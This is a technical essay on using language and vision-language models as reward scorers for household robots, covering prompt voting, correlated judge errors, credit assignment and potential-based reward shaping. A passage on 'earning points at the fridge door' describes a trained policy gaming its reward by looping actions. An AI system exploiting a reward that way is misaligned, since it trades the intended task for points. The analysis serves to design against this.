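In *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Luijkx, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the robot learns the estimates as it practises. Before training, GPT-4o lists different ways to do the task. For example, a robot putting an open box in a cupboard can grasp it from the top or the side and place it vertically or horizontally. All four combinations sound reasonable, but placing the box horizontally may spill its contents, and the robot may be unable to reach the vertical position. During training,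 the robot increasingly chooses options with a high estimated return, while also favouring those it has tried less often. This can correct the language model's mistakes, but it requires practice, which offline learning doesn't allow.

### Looking for the flowerpot

The robot can't work out where to look for something from either a list of visible objects or an estimate of success. In the plant-watering example, the living room and the balcony are both sensible places to look for the flowerpot. A more capable language model may be better at predicting where people generally keep flowerpots, but it will still be wrong about some homes.

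The score should reflect this uncertainty. Suppose that the pot is in the living room with a probability of 0.7 and on the balcony with a probability of 0.3, and that the robot needs three more actions once it is in the right room. If it picks the wrong room, it goes to the other one next. With the same discount factor as before, the right room has a value of $0.99^3 \approx 0.970$ and the wrong one $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$. The expected values are:

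$$\text{living room: } 0.7 \times 0.970 + 0.3 \times 0.961 \approx 0.967$$

$$\text{balcony: } 0.3 \times 0.970 + 0.7 \times 0.961 \approx 0.964$$

The two actions are almost equally good, so a score of 2 for one and −1 for the other would greatly exaggerate the difference. The difference would be larger in a house with many rooms or for a robot that moves slowly. The calculation also shows why a scorer shouldn't penalise a sensible search just because it found nothing. The scorer can reasonably penalise a second visit to the same empty room, but it can recognise one only if the prompt lists the places the robot has already searched and what it saw there.

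Searching is harder in ALFRED than in VirtualHome. Lee and colleagues point out that the robot may have to go to the kitchen before it can find the fridge, so the scorer needs some information about the layout.

Lee and colleagues also moved objects in eight of their 25 tasks, for example by putting an apple in the fridge instead of on a desk. With detailed instructions, the success rate of Lafite-RL, which uses good, neutral and bad scores, fell from 30.4% on the original 25 tasks to 2.5%. The rate for a robot trained on the majority vote of three answers fell from 43.2% to 35.4%. The rate for Lee and colleagues' own robot fell only from 66.4% to 60.0%, but the comparison favours it because they retrained it with success and failure labels for the new layout, while the other two robots kept their old policies. The result mainly shows that information about the particular house helps.

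A designer who has a map can put it in the prompt. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give a language model a scene graph, a structured description of the rooms and objects in the whole environment. The language model breaks the task into subgoals, and a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, estimates the robot's progress from what it sees. A scene graph would settle the flowerpot question, but somebody has to build and update it.

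Yong and colleagues also gave three vision-language models a recording of a robot searching for a laptop that was initially out of view, in which progress should have risen steadily. Qwen falsely recognised the laptop and overestimated progress, and CLIP's estimates were unstable and wrong. Nova Pro gave useful estimates once the laptop was visible and the robot was approaching it. In a search for a clock, their corrected estimates from Nova Pro rose when the robot saw the clock, when it moved in front of it, and when it picked it up. Such estimates are a practical way to reward a search, although they give the robot little guidance before it first sees the target.

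False sightings are especially harmful in this system because it rewards only progress beyond the highest estimate so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the false 0.9 earns a large reward, and later progress earns nothing until the estimate exceeds 0.9. Yong and colleagues compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours and discard isolated peaks. After reinforcement learning, the robot's success rate was up to 56 percentage points higher. The gain over the best existing reinforcement learning methods was at most 5 points on familiar kinds of task and 10 on new ones, so the 56-point gain can't be credited to the vision-language model alone.

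### Object lists and camera images

In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that a policy trained on scores from text had a success rate of 62.0%, compared with 26.0% for one trained on scores from images. Text did better even though a camera image contains much of what a list of object names leaves out, such as whether the fridge door is open. The researchers suggest that the image models of the time represented household scenes too poorly for this kind of reasoning. The text scorer's task was also easier, because the objects on its list had already been identified.

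Image models have improved since then, but in early 2026 they were still uneven as sources of reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026; a different Lee) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model rated the robot's final progress from 1 to 5. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 levels on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, by 0.91. RoboReward 8B, a much smaller model the researchers trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, was off by 0.67.

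The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with the reward coming from a person or from one of two models. Success rates over 20 trials were:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Twenty trials per task is a small sample, but the gap between the two models on the monkey task is large. RoboReward's training data included many artificial failures. To create them, the researchers paired videos of successful episodes with instructions that the robot had not fulfilled, and also cut successful videos off partway through the task. Leaving out these examples raised the average error of a smaller version of the model from 0.85 to 1.45 levels.

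Unadapted models commonly classify failed attempts as successes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged each attempt by a robot learning to put a lid on a pot, and without adaptation it often accepted failures. After about 100 episodes, a robot trained with an improved prompt had a 20% higher success rate and did about as well as one trained on the true outcomes.

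A model can score the same video differently when the task is reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored 2,390 robot recordings with several equivalent instructions for each. When the rewording turned an action into a description of the goal, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave both a failing and a passing score to 30.0% of the recordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 16.4%, and the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model for 8.6%. The recordings came from RoboReward's own benchmark, which may give its models an advantage. Testing a few paraphrases is still worthwhile when household instructions are loosely worded.

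In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that a model told what the robot was supposed to do tended to assume that the robot had done it. When they showed GPT-5.3 a robot folding a shirt and told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, the model wrote a program that rewarded any change between video frames. Their method reduces this tendency to see success where there is none by turning the video into text before scoring it. A vision-language model first describes the video without knowing the instruction, but with a list of relevant and irrelevant objects so that it mentions the right ones. In a separate query, the model receives the instruction and the description, but not the video, and writes a criterion for success before it scores each moment.

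On three real-robot tasks, this method improved success rates by 95%, 15% and 45% over other reward models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it roughly matched specially trained reward models on three benchmarks, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra surpassed them all. So the large disadvantage images had in 2024 is no longer a good guide to what current models can do. The method also keeps part of the advantage of text, because the model scores a written account of what happened.

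Perception remains a weak point even in strong models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so such mistakes are now fairly rare, but they still add up in a large dataset. A scorer that mislabels 3% of the steps in 8,000 six-step recordings makes 1,440 mistakes.

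Better perception doesn't help if the camera is pointing the wrong way. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, some of which lacked the view needed to judge the task. None of the evaluators signalled that the view was missing. Similarly, a robot at the wall shelf can't see the fridge door, so the scorer lacks that information whether it receives an image or a list of objects. The prompt should therefore allow "cannot tell" as an answer, and the software should record it separately from a score of 0, which means the action makes no difference.

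## Combining scores from several prompts

The five prompts gave the step "grab apple" candidate rewards of 2, 1, −2, −2 and 2. Lee and colleagues settle such disagreements with CoREN (consistency-guided reward ensemble), which first holds three votes on the five answers. One vote counts every answer, and the other two each leave out answers that fail a check. A small neural network then learns how much weight to give each vote, using recordings labelled as successes or failures.

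Voting on a language model's answers goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). That method prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several lines of reasoning, and keeps the most frequent final answer. It improved four models' results on arithmetic and commonsense questions. Voting suits arithmetic because there are so many possible wrong numbers that two faulty calculations rarely produce the same one. A rubric from −2 to 2 has only four wrong answers, so wrong scores will coincide much more often. Repeated sampling also can't correct a fault in the prompt, since every sample starts from the same text. Lee and colleagues therefore used five prompts: one plain, three with different demonstrations, and one with written-out reasoning.

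### Three votes

All three votes use the same formula. If $R_n$ is the score from prompt $n$ and $P$ is the set of prompts that count, the result is

$$r = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{n \in P} \mathbb{1}[R_n = s]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if prompt $n$ gave the score $s$ and 0 otherwise, so the formula picks the score with the most votes. In the plain vote, $P$ contains all five prompts.

The second vote counts a prompt's score only if the scorer, given that prompt, correctly names the relevant objects. GPT-4 wrote reference answers to 139 questions about which visible objects matter for a task. For each situation, the system picks the question with the most similar scene and adds it to the scoring prompt. It then compares the scorer's answer with the reference answer using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the similarity is below 0.5, the vote leaves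 out that prompt's score.

Lee and colleagues print two reference answers that contain mistakes. One is "desk, cat", but the visible objects are paper, a computer screen, a desk, a keyboard, a mouse and a mug. A scorer that correctly answers "desk" may still pass because the similarity threshold is lenient, but passing is then weak evidence that the answer was right. The other reference answer lists the wall shelf and the cereal but omits the fridge, which the demonstration in the reasoning prompt includes for the same visible objects. Two examples can't show how common such errors are among the 139, but a person could read through them all in an afternoon.

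The third vote tests whether a prompt's top-scored actions make sense together. For each prompt, the system lists the top-scored action at every step of a recording and asks the language model whether the robot could complete the task by carrying out these actions in order. If the model answers "impossible", the vote excludes that prompt's scores for the listed actions but still counts its scores for other actions. If a prompt's list has "put cereal in fridge" before "open fridge", the check should catch the error, but it also removes the same prompt's correct score for "grab cereal". The system also asks a follow-up question about which steps are in the wrong order, but the published formula uses only the first answer.

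As written, this check can also reject perfect scores. Suppose that the robot finds the wall shelf, goes to the sofa, and fails at one more action before the recording ends. The best action was "find wall shelf" at the first step, "grab cereal" at the second, and "find wall shelf" again at the third, because the robot had left the shelf empty-handed. Carried out in order, these three actions don't put the cereal in the fridge, because the third was best only after the robot had failed to take the second. Expert demonstrations don't have this problem, but most of the recordings are failures.

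The check also takes many queries. To find the top-scored action, the system needs scores for all 58 actions at each step, so a six-step recording takes 6 × 58 × 5 = 1,740 queries, unless the system can reuse answers from identical situations. The plain vote needs scores only for the six actions the robot took, which takes 30 queries.

### Learning the weights

The second stage combines the plain vote $r^C$, the object-check vote $r^S$ and the sequence-check vote $r^T$ into one reward for each step $t$:

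$$\hat{r}_t = w^C_t r^C_t + w^S_t r^S_t + w^T_t r^T_t$$

A network based on the language model BERT reads the observation, the action and the instruction, and outputs the three weights, which are positive and add up to 1. If the votes are −2, 2 and −2 and the weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the reward is −0.4 + 1.4 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Nobody labels the correct weights. The network learns them by making the summed reward of each labelled recording match its success flag $f$:

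$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \gamma^t \hat{r}_t - \alpha f\right)^2\right]$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing the sum by the largest possible total, as described earlier, keeps long episodes from scoring higher than short ones. For the flags, Lee and colleagues report using one successful and one failed recording, presumably per task. If so, only about 50 of the 8,000 recordings had a label.

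Because the weights add up to 1, the reward lies between the lowest and the highest of the three votes. If all three votes for a useless action are 2, the reward is 2 whatever the network has learned.

### Results in two simulators

Lee and colleagues trained a policy with 117 million parameters on the VirtualHome recordings and tested it on 250 new instructions, half detailed and half abstract. These instructions covered the same 25 tasks as the training data, which included an expert demonstration of each. The test therefore shows only whether the robot can recognise a familiar task in new words.

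The table gives success rates in percent. The first five robots learned offline from the same recordings and differ in their rewards. The last two use Gemini 1.0 Pro to choose actions while they work.

| Method | Detailed | Abstract | Detailed, objects moved | Abstract, objects moved | ALFRED, detailed | ALFRED, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoREN | 66.4 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 72.0 | 56.8 |
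| Vote on three samples from one prompt | 43.2 | 40.8 | 35.4 | 31.3 | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| Lafite-RL | 30.4 | 17.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 39.2 |
| Scoring whole episodes | 20.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 46.4 | 14.4 |
| Sparse reward only | 5.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| SayCan | 72.0 | 6.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 81.6 | 52.4 |
| ProgPrompt | 72.8 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 14.6 | 68.8 | 48.0 |

The gap between CoREN and sparse reward is too large to be chance. Having successes in the data isn't enough, since the sparse-reward robot also had the expert demonstrations and still failed on about 19 of 20 instructions. It would be useful to compare both with a robot trained only to imitate the 25 demonstrations, because that approach needs no scorer.

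SayCan and ProgPrompt did slightly better than CoREN on detailed instructions but much worse on abstract ones. Lee and colleagues attribute CoREN's advantage to its training data, for which a language model wrote many versions of each instruction. That advantage is useful to a household that wants 25 known chores done, but it doesn't mean that a small policy handles vague requests better than Gemini does.

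CoREN does better in the comparison with moved objects because it was retrained, as the previous section explained. The retraining changed only the weights and kept the original scores. This is the best argument for the second stage, because new success flags take far fewer resources to collect than a new round of queries.

Results on ALFRED give some independent support. The researchers kept the VirtualHome prompts but built 25 new tasks, again with 250 instructions, and CoREN again came first among the robots trained offline. The other results are erratic. Lafite-RL succeeded on 8.0% of the detailed instructions and 39.2% of the abstract ones, although the abstract ones should be harder. When objects moved, the success rate of repeated sampling fell from 32.8% to zero, while CoREN reached 66.7%. Such large differences suggest that a single training run can go badly wrong, and the published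 tables report no spread across repeated runs.

### Which parts helped

Several of these comparisons are unequal. CoREN uses five prompts and two checks, the repeated-sampling robot uses three answers from one prompt, and Lafite-RL uses one answer. CoREN also learns from success flags, which repeated sampling ignores. CoREN's 23-point lead over repeated sampling therefore combines the effects of more queries, different prompts, the checks and the success flags.

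The fairest comparisons are those that start from the same five answers:

| Combination | Detailed | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Object-check vote | 52.0 | 45.6 |
| Sequence-check vote | 45.6 | 41.6 |
| Plain and object-check votes, learned weights | 64.8 | 52.0 |
| Plain and sequence-check votes, learned weights | 53.6 | 51.2 |
| Object-check and sequence-check votes, learned weights | 57.6 | 50.4 |
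| Average of all three votes | 53.6 | 43.2 |
| Vote on all three votes | 60.8 | 55.2 |
| All three votes, learned weights | 66.4 | 57.6 |

Varying the prompt seems to have done little by itself. The plain vote on five prompts reached 47.2% on the 125 detailed instructions, compared with 43.2% for three samples from one prompt. That is a difference of five instructions, and the plain vote also used two more answers.

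Most of the improvement came from combining votes. The plain and object-check votes, combined with learned weights, reached 64.8%. Adding the sequence check gained 1.6 points on detailed instructions (two instructions) and 5.6 points on abstract ones (seven instructions). On its own, the sequence-check vote did slightly worse than the plain vote. This check is the reason for scoring all 58 actions, so a designer with a limited budget could drop it first.

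Learned weights beat a simple vote among the three results by 5.6 points on detailed instructions and 2.4 points on abstract ones. At a success rate of 66%, the standard error for 125 instructions is about 4 points, so either difference could be due to chance. The lead over averaging is more convincing, at 12.8 points on detailed instructions and 14.4 on abstract ones.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of prompts. Success on detailed instructions was 36.8% with one prompt, 50.4% with three, 66.4% with five and 69.6% with seven. Going from five to seven required 40% more scoring queries and led to success on only four more instructions, which could be chance. The earlier gains are larger, but the type of prompt changed along with the number. The single prompt was the one with reasoning, and the set of five added the plain prompt and one with different demonstrations to the previous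 three. The scorer also answered with some randomness, so part of the benefit may come from having more samples. Comparing five different prompts with five samples from one prompt, with the same checks applied to both, would separate the effect of varying the prompts from the effect of taking more samples.

No combination of prompts made up for a weak scorer. With all five prompts and both checks, LLaMA3-8B led to a success rate of 12.0% and PaLM to 16.8%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and 66.4% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini with a single prompt led to three times the success rate of LLaMA3-8B with five. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. A more reliable current model would make fewer errors for a vote to correct, so extra prompts probably help less now.

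### When the answers split between 2 and −2

Voting ignores the order of the scores. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a robot is making an apple sandwich, and the five prompts score "put apple on bread slice" at 2, −2, 2, −2 and 1. The highest and lowest scores tie with two votes each. The voting formula has no rule for ties, so whether the step earns the best or the worst possible reward depends on a detail of the software. The median of the five scores is 1 and the mean is 0.2.

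With two 2s and two −2s, the median equals the fifth prompt's answer, so it can jump as far as the vote. The mean changes less, moving only from −0.4 to 0.4 as the fifth answer goes from −2 to 2. But it assumes equal distances between the levels, and a mean near zero suggests a harmless action, although none of the five answers was near zero. Under the shared rubric, a split like this usually reflects a disagreement about feasibility, and checking the precondition would settle it better than any way of combining the scores.

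Good evidence from other kinds of judging supports averaging. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared ways of reading a score from a model's token probabilities. The models rated pairs of chatbot responses for which people had already chosen the better one. The mean score matched people's choice more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, its accuracy on one benchmark was 84.0% with the most likely score, 84.6% with the median and 88.0% with the mean. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.2%, 73.6% and 79.3%. The most likely score produced ties in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama.

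Reasoning reduced the mean's advantage over the most likely score. After writing out an explanation, the judges put most of the probability on one score, so the two were nearly the same. Judges that gave scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean. These were 2024 models judging text, though, and a scorer that has to work out whether a fridge is open may well need to reason first.

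CoREN's results are compatible with this finding, although averaging the three votes gave 53.6% and voting on them gave 60.8%. Each vote had already reduced up to five answers to one before CoREN averaged them, and the three results share most of their input. A designer would want to compare the mean or median of the five original answers, which Lee and colleagues don't report. Computing either requires no additional queries if the raw answers are kept.

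Wang and colleagues also tested a cautious mean, which subtracts a penalty for answers below the average. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary mean, at 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall. For the sandwich scores, the two −2s fall short of the mean by 2.2 each, so the penalty is $\sqrt{2 \times 2.2^2 / 5} \approx 1.39$ and the cautious score is 0.2 − 1.39 = −1.19. The penalty suits rewards because wrongly approving an action does more damage than wrongly rejecting one. But correct actions also lose reward when the prompts disagree about them.

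The published examples are not a safe guide for reproducing CoREN's votes. Of the nine voting results, three in each of three examples, four contradict the voting formula, four are ties, and only one clearly follows from the formula. In one example, after the robot has already put the cat in the bath, the prompts give "find bathtub" scores of −1, 2, −1, 2 and 2. The printed result of the plain vote is −1, although 2 has a majority. The PDF and the web version contain the same values, so this isn't a conversion error. The mistakes may be confined to the printed examples, so they don't show that the experiments used faulty votes.

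### Errors that all the prompts share

Voting works best when judges make their mistakes independently. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority is right 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time and four of the judges are superfluous. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$:

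$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five prompts are worth 1.67 independent ones and seven are worth 1.75. No number of prompts could exceed 2.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors in choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Their ten judges were five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different styles.

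Their data also allow a comparison closer to CoREN's design. The errors from two prompts for the same model were slightly less correlated than those from different models on one dataset (0.08 lower), but considerably more correlated on another (0.19 higher). It's therefore uncertain how much more independent the errors become when a designer rewords a prompt, and the answer may depend on the task.

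Better models still make correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Voting raised their accuracy to 93.3%, a smaller gain than for five small models, which went from 66% to 70.5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an even lower figure. Its nine models, from seven families, were worth 2.2 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model reached 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the answers closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Some of the shared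 errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since Kohli included many items on which people disagreed. Household instructions can be ambiguous too, so the practical lesson still holds.

The input to CoREN's prompts is another source of shared error. If the object detector misses the cereal, all five prompts contain the same incomplete list, and all five answers will probably be that "grab cereal" is impossible. None of the prompts contains the location of the flowerpot, either. A designer who sends only disputed steps to a person for review would miss such mistakes when the answers are unanimous. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate shared errors before relying on a vote.

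### Which step earned the success?

Success flags add information that no prompt contains, because they record what happened in the house. But many different sets of step rewards add up to the same episode total. If the cereal episode should total 1, each of the six steps could receive 1/6, "close fridge" could receive 1 and the others 0, or the first step could receive 5, the second −4 and the others 0.

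Fitting step rewards to an episode's total in this way is called return decomposition. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as ill-posed because there are far fewer episode labels than steps. A set of rewards can fit every total and still be useless for training. The paper's method predicts the total from a random subset of the steps. If the subset contains two of the six cereal steps, for example, the program triples the sum of their rewards. If every step earns 1/6, the prediction is always 1. If only "close fridge" earns a reward of 1, the prediction is 3 when the subset includes that step and 0 otherwise. The method therefore favours evenly spread rewards. This makes learning more stable, but a wasted step in a successful episode then earns about as much as a useful one.

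CoREN has less freedom, because each reward must lie between the lowest and highest of the three votes. The flags affect a reward only where the votes differ, but they can still make it misleading there. If $\alpha = 1$ and we ignore the discount, a success flag of 1 equals the largest possible total after the division, so training pushes the reward for every step of a successful recording towards that step's highest vote. This does no harm here because the successes are expert demonstrations, but it would reward detours if successful recordings contained them.

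Failures are harder to handle. Lee and colleagues give the flag for a failure as 0 in the main text and −1 in the appendix. With −1, training pushes the reward for every step towards its lowest vote. If the robot does everything right and then sits on the sofa with the fridge open, training lowers the reward for "grab cereal" as well as for the real mistake. The successful recording raises the reward for the same action, and since the network receives the same observation, action and instruction both times, it can only learn a compromise between the two. With 0, rewards of 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 and −2 fit a failed recording perfectly, and so do the same numbers in reverse order.

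Work from 2026 shows that this problem also arises in practice when training language-model agents. *BLPO* (2026) describes an ALFWorld episode in which taking a remote control received negative credit, although the task required it. In a failed episode in a simulated web shop, choosing the requested blanket size was a correct step. The method compares such steps with steps that play the same role in other tasks, such as picking up CDs or toilet paper, which made the credit positive in both cases. *AdaStep* is more cautious. Because an episode's return also depends on what happens after a step, the method reduces the step's credit when later events account for most of the variation in returns. Both methods need many comparable attempts, which are easier to collect during online training than from a fixed set of recordings.

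Other methods use episode labels differently. *Latent Reward* (2024) uses a language model to help describe each step with several numbers that represent different aspects of performance, then learns a reward from those numbers by fitting it to the episode's outcome. CoREN's three votes, by contrast, all estimate the same thing. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* learns step rewards from preferences between whole episodes, so it also needs no labels for individual steps.

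The most useful comparison for a household robot may be *SPA-RL* (2025), in which Wang, Leong and colleagues attached a small network to a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the network to assign each step a contribution, so that the contributions add up to the episode's outcome. They added a second signal, 1 if the environment could carry out the action and 0 if it couldn't. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the agent succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for an agent trained on the final outcome alone. Removing either signal lowered the rate to 77.6%. The feasibility signal therefore helped about as much as the learned contributions, and it doesn't require estimating how much each step contributed, because the simulator reports whether each action worked. A designer whose recordings include that information can use it directly.

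## Turning scores into a reward

The simplest way to turn scores into a reward is to use each action's score, unchanged, as the reward for that action and have the learning algorithm add up the rewards. This can teach the robot the wrong behaviour even if the scorer judges every action correctly.

### Earning points at the fridge door

Suppose that each correct next step scores 2, that success adds 1, and that an episode lasts at most 40 steps. Ignoring the discount, a robot that puts the cereal away earns 6 × 2 + 1 = 13. A second robot finds the wall shelf, grabs the cereal and finds the fridge, which earns 6, and then opens and closes the fridge until time runs out. In the remaining 37 steps it opens the door 19 times, for 38 points, and closes it 18 times. Its total depends on the score for closing the door while it is still holding the cereal:

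| Score for closing | Opening and closing until time runs out | Putting the cereal away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 13 |
| −1 | 26 | 13 |
| −2 | 8 | 13 |

All three scores are plausible, because only the fourth of Lee and colleagues' prompts has a suitable level for this action, which is −2.

The example assumes that the scorer gives a 2 to every reopening. Each score is reasonable by itself, because a robot standing in front of a closed fridge with the cereal in its hand should open the fridge. A scorer might give a lower score because of the repetition in the list of completed actions, but the published rubrics don't require this.

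Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, two of the three loops earn more than finishing does: the loops earn 36.9, 22.2 and 7.6 points, and finishing earns 12.7. Having the robot eventually do the task doesn't help much either. A robot that could keep track of time would open and close the door 17 times and then finish at the last moment, which earns 47 points if closing scores 0.

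The robot can keep gaining points from the loop because opening and closing the door brings it back to where it was, with more points than before. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) found that the harm done by errors in a learned reward function depends on the largest total reward that any loop offers. A designer could search for loops that gain points and adjust the scores, as the −2 for closing does here. But with 58 actions there are a lot of loops to check, such as grabbing the cereal and putting it back on the shelf.

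The problem is older than language models. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a simulated bicycle from 1998 that earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around its starting point. The obvious remedy is to take back the reward when the bicycle turns around.

### Paying for changes in a potential

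Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general method. A potential function $\Phi$ attaches a number to each state. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task's own reward $R$ plus a shaping reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the cereal task, let $\Phi$ be the share of the six steps that the robot has completed and not undone. It is 0 at the start, 1/6 after the robot finds the wall shelf, and 5/6 when the cereal is in the open fridge. At the end of the episode, $\Phi$ goes back to 0, for a reason explained below. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards are:

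| Action | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find wall shelf | 0 | 1/6 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Grab cereal | 1/6 | 2/6 | 0.163 | 0 | 0.163 |
| Find fridge | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.162 | 0 | 0.162 |
| Open fridge | 3/6 | 4/6 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Put cereal in fridge | 4/6 | 5/6 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.158 |
| Close fridge | 5/6 | 0 | −0.833 | 1 | 0.167 |

The robot now gets a similar reward after every correct step instead of one reward at the end. If it closes the fridge too early, the potential falls from 4/6 to 3/6 and the robot receives a reward of −0.172, so it loses slightly more than it earned by opening the door.

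To see why no loop can pay, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of $N$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the robot arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves. The discount is the same both times, so the two terms cancel, as in any telescoping sum. If the final potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the robot's actions can't change. The shaping rewards therefore add the same amount to every episode with the same starting state. In the example that amount is 0, so finishing the task has the same return as with the sparse reward, 0.951, and playing with the fridge door until time runs out has a return of 0.

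The same sum works from any later state, so shaping lowers every action value in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$:

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

When the robot is in front of the closed fridge, the potential is 0.5. Shaping lowers all 58 action values by this amount, so the best action does not change. The value of opening the fridge falls from 0.980 to 0.480, and the value of going to the sofa falls from 0.961 to 0.461.

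The formal proof uses the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

Here $Q^*$ is the action value under the best policy. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, and its solution is $Q^* - \Phi$. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

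Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or a positive linear transformation may make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Adding up raw scores can still work, as it did in the cereal task, where scoring closing at −2 made the sum favour finishing. But the designer would need to know that no other loop earns a positive total score, and potential-based shaping makes that knowledge unnecessary.

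### The end of the episode and a steady potential

The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ drops out of the sum only if the final potential is 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which nonzero final potentials can make a robot prefer the wrong final state. The right state has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the wrong one has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The right state then adds $100 + 10\gamma$ to the return and the wrong one adds $1000\gamma$, so the robot prefers the wrong one whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

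The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whichever state the episode ends. This includes episodes that run out of time, which are easy to overlook because the robot may be anywhere when they end. The same state keeps its normal potential in episodes that pass through it. In the cereal task, a robot standing in front of the open fridge when the episode ends at step 40 loses its 4/6.

The cancelling also requires the number added on arrival to equal the number subtracted on departure. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that earlier proofs assumed a potential that never changes. The guarantee also holds for potentials that change during training, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note when reviewing that work in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but only if those two numbers still match.

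A language model can easily distort the reward by scoring the same situation differently each time it is queried. If the software queries it once when the robot arrives and again when it leaves, the robot may gain 0.6 on arrival and lose only 0.4 on departure, keeping 0.2 it shouldn't have. Random differences average out over many episodes and only make learning noisier, but systematic ones, such as those caused by using different prompts for the two queries, do not average out. It's safer to query the model once per situation and save the score, which also requires fewer queries.

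Partial observability is less of a problem here than one might expect. If the scorer can't see the fridge door, its potential may be wrong, but the error still cancels when the rewards are summed.

### When the score belongs to an action

The scores from −2 to 2 can't directly replace $\Phi$, because a potential rates a situation and these scores rate an action. "Open fridge" deserves a 2 at one point in the cereal task and might deserve a 2 at the very start of another task, so the score doesn't measure how far the robot has got.

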